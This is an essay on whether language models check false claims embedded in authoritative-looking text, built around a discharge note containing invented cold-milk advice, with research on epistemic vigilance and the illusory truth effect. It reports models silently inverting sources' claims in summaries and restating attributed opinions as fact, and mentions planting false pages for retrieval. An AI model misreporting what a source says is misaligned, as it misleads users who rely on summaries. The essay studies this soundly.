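# Do language models check the claims in authoritative-looking text?

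## What it means for a model to take up a claim from a text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, base their answers on what they learned in training and on any text they receive with the question, such as a report, a web page, an email, or the output of another program. Some of the claims in such text are false, and the person asking usually hasn't asked the model to check them. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how people decide whether to believe what they hear and read. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models to find out whether their answers depend on what a text claims and who makes those claims, or on how expert the text sounds.

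### A discharge note with one false line

Suppose doctors write a discharge note for a patient going home from hospital after bleeding from an inflamed gullet (esophagitis). The diagnosis, medicines, doses and follow-up date are correct, but the note also includes a made-up recommendation to drink cold milk for the symptoms. A user pastes the note into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a similar example that researchers tried on real models.

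The line about milk is an *embedded claim*, a statement in the text that the user's question does not ask the model to check. The *context* is all the text the model has when it answers. Here that is the note, the request for a summary, and any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot. Often the user types only a question, and software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the context. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The user may then never see the text the answer is based on.

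A model's *prior knowledge* is what it would answer without the note. One can test this by asking in a fresh conversation whether cold milk is a good treatment for a bleeding gullet. A single yes-or-no question is unreliable, because models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, therefore counted an answer as a model's own belief only if the model gave it under every rewording of the question and rejected the alternatives.

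If the model rejects the milk advice in the fresh conversation, the note contradicts its prior knowledge, which is called a *knowledge conflict*. Two texts can also conflict with each other, as when the software retrieves a treatment guideline that rules the milk out. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists a further kind, within the model's own knowledge, which appears when rewording a question changes the model's answer. Checking prior knowledge matters because if a model with no settled view on milk and esophagitis passes the advice along, that shows a gap in its medical knowledge rather than deference to discharge notes.

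Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The experimenter can check this reasoning as well as the summary, since it may contain doubts about the milk that are missing from the summary.

A model gets both the prior knowledge and the habits it brings to a note from training, which runs in stages. In pretraining, it learns patterns from an enormous body of text and gains what *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, calls "knowledge without behavior". Fine-tuning on examples then teaches it to answer in the right form, such as giving a summary when asked for one. Preference training pushes it toward answers that score higher with a person or a small model that predicts human preferences. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. These last two categories overlap. The *International AI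 Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training, as one branch of reinforcement learning, alongside another that takes its rewards from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

That sequence doesn't guarantee that the model ever practices checking a line in a discharge note. A judge who compares two summaries may simply prefer the tidier one. *What Broke & Why* points out that reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes.

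### Four things a model can do with the claim

The model can report the claim with attribution, as in "The note recommends cold milk for the symptoms," which is true even if the advice is bad. It can also reason from the claim as a supposition. If the user asks whether the note's plan would suit someone who cannot digest lactose, the model should answer that the milk would be a problem, and it can do so without taking a position on whether milk helps esophagitis. It can assert the claim as fact, for example by telling a user who later asks what helps an inflamed esophagus that cold milk soothes it. Or it can act on the claim. AI agents are models with access to tools such as a web browser or a mail program, and an agent arranging the patient's home care might put the milk into the instructions it sends out or order it with the groceries.

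A model has shown that it takes a claim to be true only when it asserts the claim or acts on it. Repeating the claim in a summary doesn't show this, because someone who asks for a summary wants to learn what is in the note. If the summary left out the instruction about milk, a doctor using it to review the patient's care would not learn that the record contains a bad instruction.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of short documents, each written as an institution's announcement of the result of a large study. The documents in a pair shared a template and differed only in the central claim, which agreed with what models treat as true in one and contradicted it in the other. The researchers asked models to summarise the documents and accepted only a plain report of the claim, with or without a separate disclaimer after it. They counted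 everything else as a failure, including softened verbs ("alleges" where the source had "confirmed"), inserted labels such as "debunked", refusals, and what they call silent inversion, where the summary states the opposite of the source's claim without signalling the change. For the discharge note, a silent inversion would be a summary in which the doctors tell the patient to avoid milk.

Every model tested reported the agreeable documents faithfully more often than the disagreeable ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and faithfully summarised about two thirds of the documents that contradicted its prior knowledge. In one open model, Tulu-3 70B, silent inversion on safety-related topics rose from 6.2% of summaries after fine-tuning on examples to 46.9% after preference training. A researcher studying whether models resist misinformation could score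 the same outputs as successes. Whether that is fair depends on the task, which here was to summarise. In the milk example, the best output is probably the one with the disclaimer, because the reader learns both what the note contains and that the advice looks wrong.

A model can go from reporting advice to giving it just by leaving out the words "the note recommends". In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found this kind of error when they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM about 300 documents on the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. Twelve of the 40 responses contained at least one unsupported statement. Few of these were invented names or numbers. More typically, a model restated a senator's opinion from a hearing as a fact about the dangers of TikTok, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. The rate means little because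 the sample is small, covers one topic and had a single annotator, but the kind of error is easy to recognise. The bullet point "Drink cold milk" in a summary is a borderline case. It is a report under the heading "What the note recommends", but it works as an instruction once somebody forwards it to the patient.

Language models also have trouble telling whether a text endorses a claim or only quotes it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) tested models on texts that quote misinformation in order to rebut it, and GPT-4 mistook 23.44% of them for texts that spread it. Models have improved a great deal since then, but many experimenters use a model to grade other models' outputs, and a grader that confuses quoting with endorsing would get the milk summary wrong.

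### Why the task has to be part of the result

How much a text influences a model depends on what the model is asked to do with it. Sun and colleagues showed this by changing the instruction while keeping the knowledge conflict the same. Their passages agreed with the model's prior knowledge, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model might attribute the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder. A passage that gives the pull of Mars as the cause is then a plausible contradiction, and one that gives a dance party as the cause is an absurd one.

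When the task was only to copy out the relevant sentence, a conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge made little difference. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd one and 33.7% with a plausible but conflicting one. So plausible passages led it to give wrong answers to questions it otherwise answered reliably. But when it was told to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones, which means that its prior knowledge was still affecting its answers. GPT-5.2 relied too much on the text in one task and too little in the other, so neither result alone measures how far it trusts documents.

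The wording of a request can affect whether a model objects to a false claim, even when the claim is in plain view. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) took false statements from exam questions and put them to seven models in five languages. Some prompts asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or study material on it, or a professor asked for academic papers. Most of the models objected less often when asked for material, though two Qwen models hardly differed. Across all the requests for material, 65.3% of responses contained some objection, and 29.4% mixed objection with affirmation, which could leave a reader unsure what the model had said about the statement. A user who asks for reading on a false statement, like the user who asks for a summary of the note, hasn't asked whether the claim is true.

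Most experiments on trust in sources measure what a model asserts. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, give a model four sources that disagree about a quantity and have it settle on one number. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ask a question, then tell the model that a named website gives a different answer, and measure how far the model's second answer moves from its first. According to Science-Based Medicine, the Mount Sinai researchers instead asked directly whether a recommendation contained anything medically incorrect. The model was then being asked to check the claim about milk, so the claim was no longer embedded in the text of another task. A model that still accepts it has failed an easier test than the summary task. None of these experiments has a model act on what it read, although that is when a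 false line in a note would do harm without a human reader in between.

### Register, and what it is not

The discharge note is recognisable by its headings, clipped sentences, drug names with doses, and abbreviations that only hospital staff read with ease. Linguists call this kind of language a *register*. Argamon (2019), in *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis*, adopts the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad's definition of a register as a variety of language "associated with a particular situation of use". The words and constructions by which people recognise a register follow from that situation because they serve it, as abbreviations serve doctors in a hurry. Some linguists use "register" only for vocabulary and grammar, and "genre" for the overall structure of a text. For the question of trust, it is more useful to take vocabulary, format and manner together, since a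 forger would copy all of them.

Software can detect a text's register, or manner of writing, without checking any facts. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) took web text that an automatic classifier had sorted into nine main registers, including instructions, opinion, narrative and discussion forums, and trained a separate small model on each. The models' scores on standard tests differed markedly. Pretraining therefore exposes a model to many examples of each register, and the model presumably learns which kinds of statement usually go with each one.

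Three other properties of a text tend to vary with its register, and an experiment has to separate their effects. One is the identity of the source, which may not match the register, as when a gastroenterologist texts a friend in lower case or a prankster writes a flawless discharge note. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolate the effect of identity by presenting the competing facts as bare tables and changing only the name of the source above each.

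Content is harder to separate from manner. The advice to drink cold milk can be the same in a discharge note and a chatty forum post. But anyone who rewrites the post as a clinical note will be tempted to add an amount and a frequency, because clinical notes have them, and these additions change the claim. Statistical reports raise the same problem, because a sentence about the study's method is part of the manner and, if it is true, also evidence.

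The remaining property is processing fluency, which is how easily a person reads and understands a statement. Expert register often lowers it. Most patients would find the clinical instruction "Pt to take cold milk PO PRN" harder to read than "The patient should take cold milk by mouth as needed." If a reader for whom this is true trusts the clinical version more, ease of reading cannot be the reason.

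### The question, stated exactly

Four texts are enough to put the question. Two are discharge notes and two are forum posts. In each pair, one text contains a sound recommendation, say to keep taking the prescribed medicine, and the other contains the cold milk. Let $A(r, v)$ be the share of trials in which the model asserts that the recommendation is good advice, where $r$ is the register and $v$ is the validity of the recommendation. Two differences then matter:

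$$\text{register effect at } v = A(\text{clinical}, v) - A(\text{forum}, v)$$

$$\text{validity effect at } r = A(r, \text{sound}) - A(r, \text{invented})$$

The register effect is how much a model's answer changes with register when content is held fixed, and the validity effect is how much it changes with validity when register is held fixed. A model that checks claims should show a large validity effect in both registers. A model that judges a text by how it sounds should show a large register effect and a small validity effect. All four texts are necessary because a model that accepts everything and a model that rejects everything both have a validity effect of zero, and an experiment with only false claims would give the model that rejects everything a perfect score.

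The ideal validity effect also depends on how the model uses the claim. If $A$ counted faithful reports in a summary, the ideal effect would be zero, because a faithful summary reports the note's advice whether or not the advice is good. Zahraei and colleagues measure that difference and treat any positive value as an error, although a positive value would be desirable for assertion and action.

It is less obvious what the register effect should be. Real discharge notes are presumably right more often than forum posts, so a model with no knowledge of its own about a recommendation has some reason to trust the note more. How much more is a question for a Bayesian account of trust. That reason weakens as the model's own grounds for judging the claim get stronger. A model that rejects cold milk in a fresh conversation has little reason to recommend it just because the advice comes with headings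 and abbreviations.

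## Epistemic vigilance: checking the speaker and checking the claim

A patient who reads the discharge note at home also has to decide whether to believe the line about milk. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) use the title phrase for the checking involved in such decisions, and argue that humans evolved mental mechanisms for it. They describe several of their assumptions as speculative, and other researchers dispute how well people's checking works.

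### Why listeners would need to check

Sperber and colleagues start from the fact that people depend heavily on each other for information. If honest mistakes were the only risk, a listener would do well to believe everyone, because other people are wrong no more often than the listener and know things the listener doesn't. But while listeners want true and useful information, speakers want to produce an effect, such as a sale or a vote, and sometimes a falsehood does that better. If speakers misled listeners often enough, listeners would do better to ignore them, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Since people do talk constantly, Sperber and colleagues conclude that listeners can filter what they hear well enough for both sides to gain on average, and that this ability evolved together with communication.

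Some symbols make it easier to see what the argument needs. Let $p$ be the share of messages that are false, $b$ the benefit of believing a true message and $c$ the cost of believing a false one. Believing everything is better than ignoring everyone as long as

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c$$

Now suppose the listener checks each message at a cost $k$, and rejects a share $d$ of the false messages and a share $f$ of the true ones. Checking is better than believing everything when

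$$p\,d\,c > (1-p)\,f\,b + k$$

The left side is the harm avoided. The right side is the value of the true information thrown away, plus the effort of checking.

The philosopher Michaelian points out in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) that the argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, lies are so common that listeners who believed everything would lose more than they gained (the first inequality fails), so communication could not survive without vigilance. In the weak version, listeners who believed everything would still gain overall, but they would gain more by checking. The weak version can hold with fewer lies, but only if checking takes little effort and is fairly accurate.

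People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without fear because everyone casually monitors where the others are going, and they pay more attention when somebody staggers or runs.

### Who is speaking, and what they say

*Source vigilance* means checking whether the speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker must be competent, with real information on the topic, and benevolent, intending to share that information with this listener. Both can change with the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

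Working this out for every speaker and topic takes effort, so people also rely on quick general impressions. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues cite, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as they did with unlimited time (a correlation of 0.73). The correlation doesn't show whether the judgments were right. Studies of children provide better evidence of source vigilance. Three-year-olds already tend to prefer informants who have been accurate before, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say false things.

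*Content vigilance* means checking what is said. A few statements can be checked without outside knowledge, such as "I am mute", which is false whenever somebody says it aloud. Listeners have to compare most others with what they already believe, but nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues propose that much of this checking happens as part of understanding. To make sense of a sentence, a listener has to recall related knowledge and draw inferences from the two together. If the inferences lead to a contradiction, the listener has found a reason for doubt with little extra effort. They call this coherence checking.

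How a listener responds to a contradiction depends on how far they trust the speaker and how firmly they hold the old belief. A listener who has guessed that Gil is in his early twenties corrects the guess when Gil says he is 29. When a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the report. The choice is harder when the listener believes that Gil is a doctor and Lucy, a trusted friend, says he is only 22. The two claims conflict because the listener believes, more firmly than either, that medical training takes many years. The listener must now doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence, and to deliberate only when neither option is clearly better.

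On this account, content vigilance can use only knowledge that comes to mind during reading. A gastroenterologist who reads the discharge note will probably notice that the line about milk conflicts with what they know. A patient who has never thought about how milk affects the gullet has nothing to check the advice against, and can judge it only by its source.

### The view that belief comes first

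According to an older tradition, people believe what they hear unless something makes them doubt it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that God had given humans a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others tell them. Tyler Burge, a contemporary philosopher, argues that a person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge's principle concerns what people may reasonably believe, while psychologists have tried to find out by experiment how people actually process what they hear.

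Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested two accounts of belief that they trace to Descartes and Spinoza. In Descartes's account, a person can understand an idea first and then judge it true or false. In Spinoza's, understanding an idea already involves accepting it, and rejecting it takes a further step. The researchers disrupted this process because the two accounts predict the same final beliefs when nothing disturbs it.

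They told 35 students that they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A computer showed 28 sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the supposed Hopi word was made up. After most of the sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as quickly as possible. At the end, the students saw the sentences again as questions and had to say whether each was true or false.

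If Descartes was right, the interruption should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount for true and false sentences. But it made little difference to the true ones, which students identified correctly 55% of the time without an interruption and 58% with one. For the false sentences, accuracy fell from 55% to 35%, and students more often remembered them as true. A general habit of answering "true" when unsure doesn't explain this, because when students mistook a new sentence for one they had seen, they called it false more often than true. However, the data are limited, since each student saw only two interrupted sentences of each kind.

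Sperber and colleagues reply that the students had no reason to check. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor makes no difference to anyone, so a sensible listener spends no effort on checking it. They cite a similar experiment from 2005 by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, in which automatic acceptance disappeared when the statements were ones whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father". They also see a logical gap in the belief-first view. If people start to check only when circumstances call for it, they must have some way of recognising those circumstances, and that is already a kind of vigilance. They suggest that listeners work out what the speaker means and, in a parallel process, assess whether to believe it.

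Later experiments also count against a general rule that people believe a statement before they assess it. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi design with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but less often when they were implausible. Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, found a similar pattern and traced part of it to guessing. People were more likely to guess that a statement had been marked true if it was plausible. An error in a memory test is therefore weak evidence about what someone believed while reading. Guessing based on plausibility doesn't explain the original result, though, since it is neither plausible nor implausible that a twyrin is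 a doctor.

A later study from Gilbert's group, *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), also counts against the reply about irrelevance. Participants read false information about a criminal defendant and then made sentencing decisions. Those who had to do something else while reading were more inclined to believe the false information, even though it was relevant to their decisions. Automatic acceptance looks too strong as a general law, but distraction does seem to make people keep false information that they would otherwise have rejected.

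### Honest speakers or watchful listeners

Michaelian accepts that people watch for deception but doubts that they are good at it. In laboratory tests, people who judge whether a stranger is lying are right about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They look for the wrong signs, such as looking away. In a survey of 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars do this, but most studies find no link between it and lying. Michaelian thinks the evidence from children doesn't help much, because the experimenters told the children in advance who was unreliable or let them see it for themselves.

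An accuracy of 54% is of little use to listeners. In the notation above, accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2}d + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f)$ when half the statements are lies, so an accuracy of 0.54 means that $d - f = 0.08$. Suppose the listeners reject 30% of true statements and therefore 38% of lies. If 100 of every 1,000 statements they hear are lies, they will reject 38 lies and 270 truths. They would be better off believing everything, unless believing a lie does far more harm than believing a truth does good.

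Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. Lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, since the liar has to invent a consistent story and avoid revealing the true one. Lying also makes most people feel bad, and a reputation for it is damaging. Listeners can therefore trust by default and start checking when a speaker behaves oddly, for instance by becoming very nervous.

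Sperber replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that the honesty Michaelian relies on is largely an effect of vigilance, because people gain less from lying when listeners are likely to catch them. The two disagree partly about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian counts only the detection of a lie as someone tells it, and treats finding out afterwards as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. But liars lose their reputations only if listeners find out, remember and tell others, and a speaker's record is one of the main things listeners check when they are vigilant about sources. Michaelian's better point is that lying takes effort and causes discomfort whether or not anyone catches the liar.

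### How gullible people are, and how to fool them anyway

Mercier, who also worked on the 2010 paper, argues in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) that people's mechanisms for checking what they are told work well. The paper reviews the evidence against the old view that humans are strongly gullible, meaning that they accept harmful messages out of undue deference. Mercier's later book, *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that attempts at mass persuasion by preachers, politicians and advertisers mostly fail. The Social Science Research Council summarises the book's central idea, "open vigilance", as being on guard against harmful beliefs while staying open to the right evidence.

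In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Vasilyeva, Smith and colleagues (2021, *Evaluating Information and Misinformation during the COVID-19 Pandemic*) showed 36 medical statements from the media, half of them true, to 1,791 people in six countries. Each statement was attributed to a source, such as a doctor, a political leader or social media, or had no source. The researchers rotated these labels so that the same statement appeared under each. People rated their confidence from 1 (very confident it is false) to 5 (very confident it is true).

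True statements averaged 3.64 and false ones 2.44, a difference of 1.20 points. Statements from a doctor averaged 3.23 and those from social media 2.97, a difference of 0.26. Whether a statement was true therefore mattered much more than who said it. But the researchers found no sign that the doctor's advantage depended on whether the statement was true. People were more inclined to believe even false statements, such as the advice to avoid mosquitoes because they transmit the coronavirus, when they came from a doctor.

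Anyone who can pass for a doctor can exploit the trust people place in doctors. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, describes how manipulators win the trust of people who are not especially gullible. Nobody has time to investigate every question, so people look for someone to rely on who shows evidence of ability, benevolence and integrity. Manipulators create the appearance of all three. They first persuade the audience that not listening would expose it to some danger or make it miss some benefit. Then they present themselves as devoted to truth and reason. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's site NewsWars advertised "a strong bias for telling the truth", and the cult leader Keith Raniere called a technique for controlling followers "Rational Inquiry". Some also encourage followers to do their own research in places that will seem to confirm the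 manipulator's claims.

In Porter's account, victims of manipulation do check the source, but they check signs that are easy to fake, so more checking may not solve the problem. Porter argues that once they trust the manipulator, correcting individual facts may not help and may even backfire, and that challenging their reasons for the trust works better.

Biologists have a similar concern about animal signals. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because a weak bird cannot easily grow an impressive one. The register of a hospital discharge note used to have a little of this protection, since imitating it convincingly took some knowledge of hospitals. Now anyone can have a chatbot produce the headings, doses and abbreviations in seconds. The register is still some evidence of where a text comes from, but much weaker evidence than it was.

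### What carries over to a language model

The evolutionary argument gives no reason to expect vigilance from a language model, because it relies on listeners suffering when others mislead them. If a chatbot repeats the advice about milk, the patient is the one harmed, and the model changes only if its developer trains it on such failures. Developers have a reason to do this, because customers may leave a chatbot that misinforms them. But that reason applies only to errors that somebody notices, and a false line in an otherwise correct note is easy to miss.

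Michaelian's reasons for trusting by default are also weaker for language models. Someone who plants a false claim on a web page for software to retrieve doesn't have to keep the story consistent in front of a listener. A page written in an afternoon can mislead models in thousands of answers. And a model that starts each conversation without notes from earlier ones has no record of which sites have misled it.

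The problem does carry over to language models. A model depends on texts by people whose interests may differ from the user's, and it can check both the speaker and the claim, as people do. It has plenty of stored knowledge that a claim might contradict. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was much better at disregarding an absurd passage than a plausible false one, which is at least what one would expect from a reader who checks for coherence. It is much harder to establish whether a model understands a claim before accepting it, or accepts it in the course of understanding it, than it was for the students in the Hopi experiment. A model's behaviour is easier to test, and the debate about humans suggests what to look for.

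### Four signs of vigilance

*Sensitivity to source* means that a model relies on the same claim more or less depending on who makes it. An experimenter can test this by keeping the milk advice fixed and attributing it to a hospital, a dairy company, or a website that was wrong in nine of its last ten answers. Porter's account is a reason for caution here, because a model that trusts a text more for its clinical headings is reacting to a sign that anyone can copy. A better test is whether the model still trusts the text after learning that an anonymous prankster wrote it.

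*Sensitivity to content* means that the model relies less on claims that contradict themselves or well-established knowledge when the source is held fixed. For assertions, this is the validity effect defined earlier. It has to hold for trusted sources too, since a hospital's note can contain an error.

A vigilant model also does both without being asked. Gilbert didn't deny that people can reject a falsehood when they try. The dispute was about what they do otherwise. The participants in the COVID-19 study knew they had to rate statements as true or false, so their good results don't show how they would have read the same statements in a news feed. One can test a model by giving it the same documents twice, once with an ordinary request such as "What should this patient do at home?" and once with an instruction to look for errors. If the model catches the error about milk only the second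 time, it has the knowledge but doesn't use it unless asked to check.

The remaining sign is *selectivity*. A listener who rejects everything avoids being deceived but learns nothing, which is why $f$, the share of true messages rejected, counts against checking in the inequality above. Suppose a model asserts sound recommendations as good advice in 90% of trials and invented ones in 40%. After its developer adds a general instruction to be sceptical of documents, the figures fall to 60% and 10%. The model repeats much less bad advice, but the gap between sound and invented is still 50 points, and it withholds a good deal of advice that patients need. An improvement in *selective discernment*, where a reader trusts invalid evidence less and valid evidence as much as before, would have made the figures 90% and 10%.

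## Ease of reading and repetition as grounds for belief

People tend to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. For example, a patient who has scrolled past the same post about cold milk three times may find the advice more believable in the discharge note, although the repeats gave no new reason to believe it. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. If so, belief depends partly on how easy a statement is to process, as well as on who says it and what it says. Repetition could similarly make a model more likely to believe a claim after reading five copies of it.

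### How much repetition matters

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements that few of them would have known to be true or false, such as that basketball became an Olympic discipline in 1925. The students rated further lists two and four weeks later. Twenty statements appeared on all three lists, and the other forty were new each time. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed level. Repetition raised the ratings of both true and false statements.

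Researchers can measure the effect by comparing people's ratings of a statement with their earlier ratings of it, or by comparing ratings of repeated and new statements in the same session. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies published up to 2006 and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations by the first method and about 0.5 by the second.

Those figures are probably a little high, because small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and, after correcting for this bias, estimated an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared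 with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect is modest but very general. Researchers have found it in five-year-olds and eighty-year-olds, with trivia, rumours, fake headlines and advertising claims, and even when they paid participants for accurate answers.

According to Ye and colleagues, the effect seems to appear regardless of where the information comes from, and labeling a source as unreliable may help only if people still remember the label when they judge the statement. A reader who checks the source properly on first reading can therefore lose the benefit a week later if they have forgotten what they found.

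### Two explanations

According to the fluency account of the effect, reading a statement leaves a trace in memory, which makes the statement easier to process the next time. The reader notices the ease, usually without knowing where it comes from, and takes it as a sign that the statement is true.

If this is right, making a statement easier to read in some other way should also make it seem truer. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by changing the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students called the less legible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more legible ones significantly more often.

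The difference was small, at 0.13 standard deviations, and may not replicate. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. This is some evidence against the fluency account, which predicts that statements seem truer when they are easier to read. After pooling their data with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

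Unkelbach and Stahl (2009) give a more careful version of the account in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*. They fitted a statistical model to people's judgments and concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but that people don't automatically interpret that ease. They also allow that someone may remember having come across the statement and deliberately count that in its favour.

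The main rival is the referential theory, which Unkelbach and Rom proposed in 2017. On this theory, people judge a statement by what they remember about the things it mentions and how well those memories fit together. Someone who has never heard of Osorno has nothing to compare the statement with. After reading it once, that person has a memory that links Osorno to Chile, and on the second reading the statement fits that memory, even though the memory came from the statement itself.

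Unlike simple familiarity, the referential theory predicts that knowing both names won't make "Osorno is in Peru" more believable to the reader, because the link between them conflicts with the one in memory. The psychologists Udry and Barber argue that the effect appears only when repeated statements keep the same meaning. The two explanations are compatible, because well-connected memories are also easier to process. But Aktepe and Heck's results are easier to reconcile with the referential theory, since a clearer colour adds nothing to memory.

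### Whether knowledge protects

Early researchers assumed that repetition matters only when people don't know the answer. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) tested this with statements that contradict common knowledge, such as that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. Repetition made such statements seem truer even to people who could name the skirt correctly when asked. The paper calls this failure to use relevant knowledge "knowledge neglect". *Repetition increases perceived truth equally for plausible and implausible statements* (Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, 2019) concluded that repetition increases belief in all statements, though the visible effect is largest for ambiguous ones.

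Researchers disagree about how to explain this, and a little algebra shows what is at stake. Let $K$ be the probability that a reader retrieves the knowledge that settles the question, $F$ the probability that the reader goes by ease, and $G$ the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. If ease comes first and knowledge matters only in its absence, the probability of calling a false statement true is

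$$F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

If knowledge comes first, it is

$$(1-K)\,[\,F + (1-F)\,G\,]$$

If repetition raises $F$ from 0.1 to 0.2 and $G$ is 0.5, the ease-first model predicts that "true" answers to a falsehood almost everyone can recognise ($K = 0.9$) will rise from 14.5% to 24%. The knowledge-first model predicts a rise from 5.5% to 6%. The two models are therefore easiest to tell apart using well-known falsehoods.

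Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better than the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges this comparison, partly because the knowledge-first model assumed that people recognise falsehoods as easily as truths. Without that assumption, the two models did about equally well on seven existing data sets.

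The same paper also reports a new experiment with 198 people, who rated how interesting 60 statements were and afterwards judged 120 statements, half of them repeated. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the ease-first model didn't. A second experiment gave 126 students a hint before each statement. Relevant hints, such as a reminder that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't, made the students much better at telling true from false, but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the ease-first model, though less well than in the first experiment. Together, the studies suggest that knowledge limits the effect of repetition without removing it.

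People who judge a statement's accuracy when they first read it are less affected by its repetition later, but the British Psychological Society reports that this works only when they already know the answer. Judging accuracy gave no protection against obscure falsehoods such as "The twenty-first U.S. president was Garfield". This is the limit on content vigilance described earlier.

### A sign that people learn to read

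Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, argues that people treat ease of processing as a sign of truth because they have learned from experience that easily processed statements are more often true in everyday life. If so, they should also be able to learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.

Unkelbach ran three experiments. The first reproduced the ordinary effect, in which people are more inclined to believe statements that are easy to read. In the second, participants went through a training phase in which the easily read statements tended to be false and the others true. Afterwards, they were less inclined to believe new statements that were easy to read. The third experiment again used colour contrast in the training, but used repetition in the test. Participants who had learned to distrust easily read statements now distrusted repeated ones as well. A rule about colours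 would not apply to repetition, so they seem to have learned something about ease in general.

On Unkelbach's account, people use ease of reading to judge whether a statement is true because it has been informative in the past, as they might use a speaker's accent or a website's design, and they use it differently once it stops being informative. But Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that people had more trouble learning to treat ease as a sign of falsehood when the training used repetition than when it used colour contrast. Perhaps people have had more practice with repetition, or perhaps repetition does something besides making a statement easier to read, as the referential theory proposes.

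Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe ease and truth as positively correlated in everyday life. One likely reason is that correct answers agree with each other, while people can be wrong in many different ways. Suppose ten web pages name the country Osorno is in. Seven give Chile, and three give Peru because they copied the same mistake. A reader who opens one page at random gets the right answer 70% of the time. A reader who opens two different pages at random and finds that they agree has the right answer 87.5% of the time. The probability that both give Chile is $\tfrac{7}{10}\times\tfrac{6}{9}=\tfrac{42}{90}$, and the probability that both give Peru is $\tfrac{3}{10}\times\tfrac{2}{9}=\tfrac{6}{90}$, so an agreed answer is right 42 times out of 48.

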